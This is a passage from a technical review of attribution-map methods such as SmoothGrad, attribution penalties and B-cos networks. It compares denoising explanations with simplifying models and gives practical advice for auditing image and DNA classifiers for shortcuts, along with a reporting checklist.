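3. Judge the maps by a measure that neither method optimised. If one method penalises roughness and the other has a cut-off chosen by insertion and deletion, use data with a known signal, or test the network's behaviour directly, as the 2026 shortcut study did. Include an edge detector and a blurred copy of the plain gradient map as controls. If the blurred copy does equally well, the more elaborate method has added nothing that the test can detect.

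4. Include a case in which the assumed structure is false. For smoothness, the label could depend on scattered pixels. For a prior about motifs, it could depend on the overall share of G and C in the sequence. A denoiser may then hide the evidence while the predictions stay the same, whereas an attribution penalty may make the network less accurate. Users need to know whether they would notice either failure.

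5. Report the failures. Zhou, Huang and Li recommend setting numerical criteria before looking at the maps, giving the distribution of results over all test cases, and explaining how any examples were chosen. For laboratory experiments, they recommend selecting targets at random from the whole range of scores and registering them in advance. If the methods disagree strongly or do little better than random scores, they advise stopping before the experiments begin.

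## Choosing an approach and stating its assumptions

A fair test can show which of two maps better explains a given model. Choosing between processing the map and changing the model is a separate decision that depends on why the map is complicated and whether anyone can still change the model.

### Two questions about complexity

In their 2025 position paper, Mehrpanah and colleagues base the choice on whether a map's complexity comes from the explanation method or the model and, if it comes from the model, whether the task needs it. If the method creates the complexity, one should fix the method. If the model is more complex than the task needs, one should simplify the model. If the task does need the complexity, a simpler model would predict worse, and only denoising can give a simple map.

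They attribute the complexity to the model, citing their theorem that links abrupt changes in a network to fine detail in its gradient maps. They consider much of this complexity unnecessary because, they report, networks with smoother activations lost only a little validation accuracy on Imagenette. They therefore advise simplifying the model first and denoising only as a last resort, since denoising explains a surrogate whose accuracy is usually unknown.

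*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary training optimises language models only for prediction, so nothing guarantees that an explanation computed afterwards will succeed. It adds that equally accurate models can work in different ways, so even a faithful explanation may describe an arbitrary one of those ways.

One argument for denoising is that some of the complexity in a model's function, such as the part of a DNA gradient that points off the simplex, doesn't affect any real prediction.

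The evidence that smoothness has little downside is also limited. It comes from five-layer networks that distinguish ten classes, and the prediction about activations failed in a vision transformer. In larger pretrained networks, SmoothGrad may not change the map much. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a change in expected frequency of 0.017 for ResNet50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.104 for their small ReLU network, although this measure can be small even when maps differ greatly.

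Smoothing can even make a map more faithful, depending on the size of the changes one cares about. Infidelity is the average squared error when a map is used to predict how the output responds to random perturbations. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that smoothing a map does not worsen its infidelity under certain conditions, and they give the formula for the map with the lowest infidelity. For Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation σ, that formula reduces to

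E[∇f(x + ε)]

which is the SmoothGrad map for the same σ. In the earlier ripple example with σ = 0.05, the infidelity at zero is 0.062 for the plain gradient and 0.005 for the smoothed one. For much smaller perturbations, the plain gradient does better.

One can also measure how closely the surrogate matches the original network. For SmoothGrad, one can average the class scores over the noisy copies of each image and treat the result as a classifier. If this classifier disagrees with the original network on 250 of 1,000 test images, the maps describe a function that gives a different answer from the network on a quarter of those images.

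The argument for simplifying the model first is therefore strong when the model doesn't exist yet, but weak when someone needs to explain decisions a network has already made, because a retrained network is a different model. The position paper also leaves a problem unsolved for each approach. Nobody knows how reliably training finds good solutions among smoother functions, and denoising still needs explicit filters whose loss of faithfulness users can calculate in advance.

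### Where each approach keeps its assumptions

Beckh and colleagues use a definition of informed machine learning that sets a useful standard for openness about assumptions. Prior knowledge must come from a source independent of the data, have a formal representation and enter the learning pipeline explicitly. A noise level chosen because the map looked better fails this standard. The number is explicit, but the belief behind it, that finer variation doesn't matter, may be unstated.

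| Approach | Assumption | Where to find it | What the map describes | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Variation within the noise scale is irrelevant | σ, often only in the code | The model's average output over noisy inputs | Anyone who can compute the model's gradients |
| Frequency filter | Fine spatial detail is irrelevant | The cut-off | The model's response to smoothed changes | Anyone who can compute the model's gradients |
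| Smooth mask or contour | The evidence is compact | The search formula | The original model's response to the permitted masks | Anyone who can run the model and try a free mask |
| DNA gradient correction | The four inputs for each base add up to 1 | The data format | The original model's response to valid mutations | Anyone with the data |
| Attribution penalty | Good maps have a stated property | The training loss and λ | The retrained model | Anyone can test its predictions; comparing it with λ = 0 takes the training data |
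| B-cos network or PiNet | A weighted sum of input features can explain the output | The architecture | The new model | Anyone can test its predictions; comparing it with an ordinary network takes the training data |

Denoisers don't change the model, so an outsider with access to it can usually expose a bad assumption by changing the denoiser's setting and recomputing the map. A penalty's assumption is easier to see because it is written as a formula, but the formula shows only what the developers wanted, not whether the model learned it. In the 2026 clothing experiment, the penalty improved the maps far more than the model's behaviour. Maps are a poor way to detect this kind of failure because training has optimised them to look right.

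### Whether a map adds anything to test cases

Some interpretability researchers object to attribution maps altogether. A map shows which features mattered for one input, so it is little help in predicting how the model will handle very different inputs. For familiar inputs, one could instead examine the test cases and see which features go with which answers.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared attribution maps directly with training examples. They showed 320 people a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw an attribution map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

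| What people saw besides the label | Accuracy, ImageNet (%) | Accuracy, dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and a Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and a smooth-mask map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and a map made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, similar images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM, which was hardly better than no explanation. On dog breeds, the smooth-mask maps and the similar images both made people significantly less accurate. These results include images altered to fool the network. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose from 84.8% with confidence alone to as much as 88.8% with a map. Nguyen and colleagues also tried plain gradients and integrated gradients in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

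The results support the objection for one common use of attribution maps, which is looking at a single map to decide whether to believe a single answer. They are less relevant to audits, which aim to discover what a network relies on rather than to judge whether a label is correct.

The best reply is that maps can help decide which test cases to inspect. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) start with a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. They leave the audited network unchanged and train two more networks, one to perform the same task on balanced data and one to predict the attribute. For each image, they divide the three networks' maps into cells and rank the cells. After subtracting what the balanced network's ranks can predict, they find the cells where the audited and attribute networks still agree.

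Finally, they group images with similar patterns, measure each group's error rate on half of the test images, and use those rates to rank the other half. The top 20% of the ranked images contained between 32% and 74% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network, compared with the 20% expected from random selection. For chest X-rays classified by a vision transformer, the figure was 57%.

This is a real but limited use for attribution maps, because the method needs labelled errors and an attribute that someone already suspects. Its maps also need careful interpretation, because each cell's score is the product of two standardised leftovers. A cell that both networks' maps rank lower than expected, with leftovers of −1.5 and −1, gets the same positive score as a cell with leftovers of 1.5 and 1. Achara and colleagues warn against reading the scores as proof of what caused a prediction.

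### Auditing a deployed image classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to audit a classifier that it cannot retrain. The auditor should explain that exact network, using plain gradients or integrated gradients alongside SmoothGrad at several noise levels. Scores that change sign or rank with the noise level need a closer look. The auditor should use the maps only to form guesses about what the network is using, such as a tag in the corner of an image. The auditor can then test those guesses by editing the images and checking whether the predictions change.

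The strongest objection to this plan is that people may not notice the problem in the maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier.

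Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the faulty network's median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without explanations. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. Among people who had been warned, the median with SmoothGrad was still 3.

Maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues took networks that did not rely on the tag and compared their maps of tagged hand X-rays with an ideal map showing only the tag. The similarity was 0.46 to 0.61, where they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

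An auditor who already suspects a particular cue should first compute the spurious score defined by Adebayo and colleagues, with or without an attribution map. The auditor takes images that lack the cue and that the network doesn't assign to the class linked with it, adds the cue, and measures the fraction that the network now assigns to that class. If 360 of 400 X-rays switch to that class, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty above 0.85 and normal below 0.1. Adding a meaningless patch of the same size provides a control, because any strange object might change the network's predictions.

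### Looking for unknown DNA motifs

A biologist looking for new motifs wants to learn about DNA and can retrain the network freely. The best choice is then to build in what is known about a motif's form but leave its sequence and position open. This means training with the frequency penalty, applying the one-hot correction to the maps, and keeping patterns that recur across several random starts.

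The main argument against this choice is that the penalty may hide the most surprising discoveries. For example, some proteins bind to two groups of three bases separated by a gap. Each group is shorter than the six or seven bases used to set the penalty's cut-off, so training discourages sharp, separate peaks at the two groups. Checking whether patterns recur across networks trained from different random starts wouldn't reveal the omission, because every network would have the same penalty.

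The biologist should therefore train a second set of networks with λ = 0 and compare the lists of motifs. A pattern that appears only with the penalty may be a real motif that the noise had hidden or a product of the penalty. To test whether the network uses the pattern, the biologist can insert it into many random sequences and compare the predictions with those for a shuffled version.

A pattern that passes this test is still only a fact about the network. Oh and Jin distinguish claims about how a phenomenon could work from claims about how it does work. To count even as a candidate for the first kind, the pattern needs support from outside the model. It might fit existing theory, agree with evidence from a system whose structure is known, or lead to a prediction that an experiment can test. For a motif, the most direct experiment is to mutate the site in real DNA and measure whether the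 protein still binds.

### Designing a new medical model

Building in prior knowledge is the better choice when a medical model is still being designed, because there is no existing network to misrepresent. The easiest place to start is the training data.

Achara and colleagues trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs from two sets of 10,000 chest X-rays. In one set, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had the condition. When a vision transformer was trained on that set, its accuracy differed by 37 percentage points between the patient groups it classified best and worst. Training on the other set, which was balanced, reduced the gap to 10 points without any penalty on the attribution maps.

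After balancing the data, the designers can train a B-cos network and an ordinary one and compare their accuracy. A penalty makes sense for features that experts know to be invalid, such as a scanner's mark. The penalty should act on the raw gradient, not on a normalised map. Sarpong and Commey describe an emerging consensus in biomedicine for using such constraints, applying several attribution methods and having experts evaluate the maps in realistic tasks.

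The most serious objection is that a convincing map may lead people to trust a network more than they should. Students in the study by Bhusal and colleagues gave higher trust ratings to networks that were less accurate overall. A penalty that draws maps towards tumours could likewise raise doctors' trust, even if the network still uses the scanner's mark.

The designers should therefore judge the network by its predictions. They can remove the mark from images that have it, add it to images that don't, and count how many predictions change. They should also report the network's accuracy for each group of patients and at a hospital that supplied no training data, alongside the same figures for the ordinary network.

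*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes comparing attribution maps as an additional audit step. If the network's maps correlate too strongly with those of a second network that predicts the suspect attribute, the developers retrain the first network until the correlation falls below a preset threshold. Repeated retraining makes a low correlation the target, so the final decision still needs a separate test of the network's behaviour.

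### What to report

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in July 2026. It covers the model, the method and the evidence, and it asks for a description of any smoothing or thresholding. It doesn't ask for the raw map, results across a range of settings or a version without the prior knowledge. A combined list would be:

1. **The question.** Name the model, the output being explained (such as a class score or a probability) and what counts as a feature.
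2. **The raw map beside the processed map.** List every step between them, including absolute values, clipping, blurring and thresholds.
3. **All settings.** Give the baseline, noise level or cut-off, number of samples or path steps, random seeds and variation between repeats. For a penalty, give its formula and λ.
4. **Results across a range of settings.** Include settings at which scores change sign or rank.
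5. **The prior knowledge in words.** Write a sentence that could turn out to be false, such as "Binding sites are unbroken stretches of at least six bases."
6. **A version without it.** Show the free mask, the unfiltered map or the network trained with λ = 0. If the networks differ, give the accuracy of each.
7. **The tests.** Report a randomisation check, a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability, as Sarpong and Commey recommend, and name the known failures that could affect this case.

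Most of this fits in a few lines. A SmoothGrad entry might read: "We used the class score before conversion to a probability and averaged gradients over 50 samples, with σ = 15% of the input range. We took absolute values after averaging and clipped the top 1% of scores. We also show maps at 5% and 30% noise and the plain gradient map. We assume that changes in the output over brightness differences smaller than σ do not matter for this audit."
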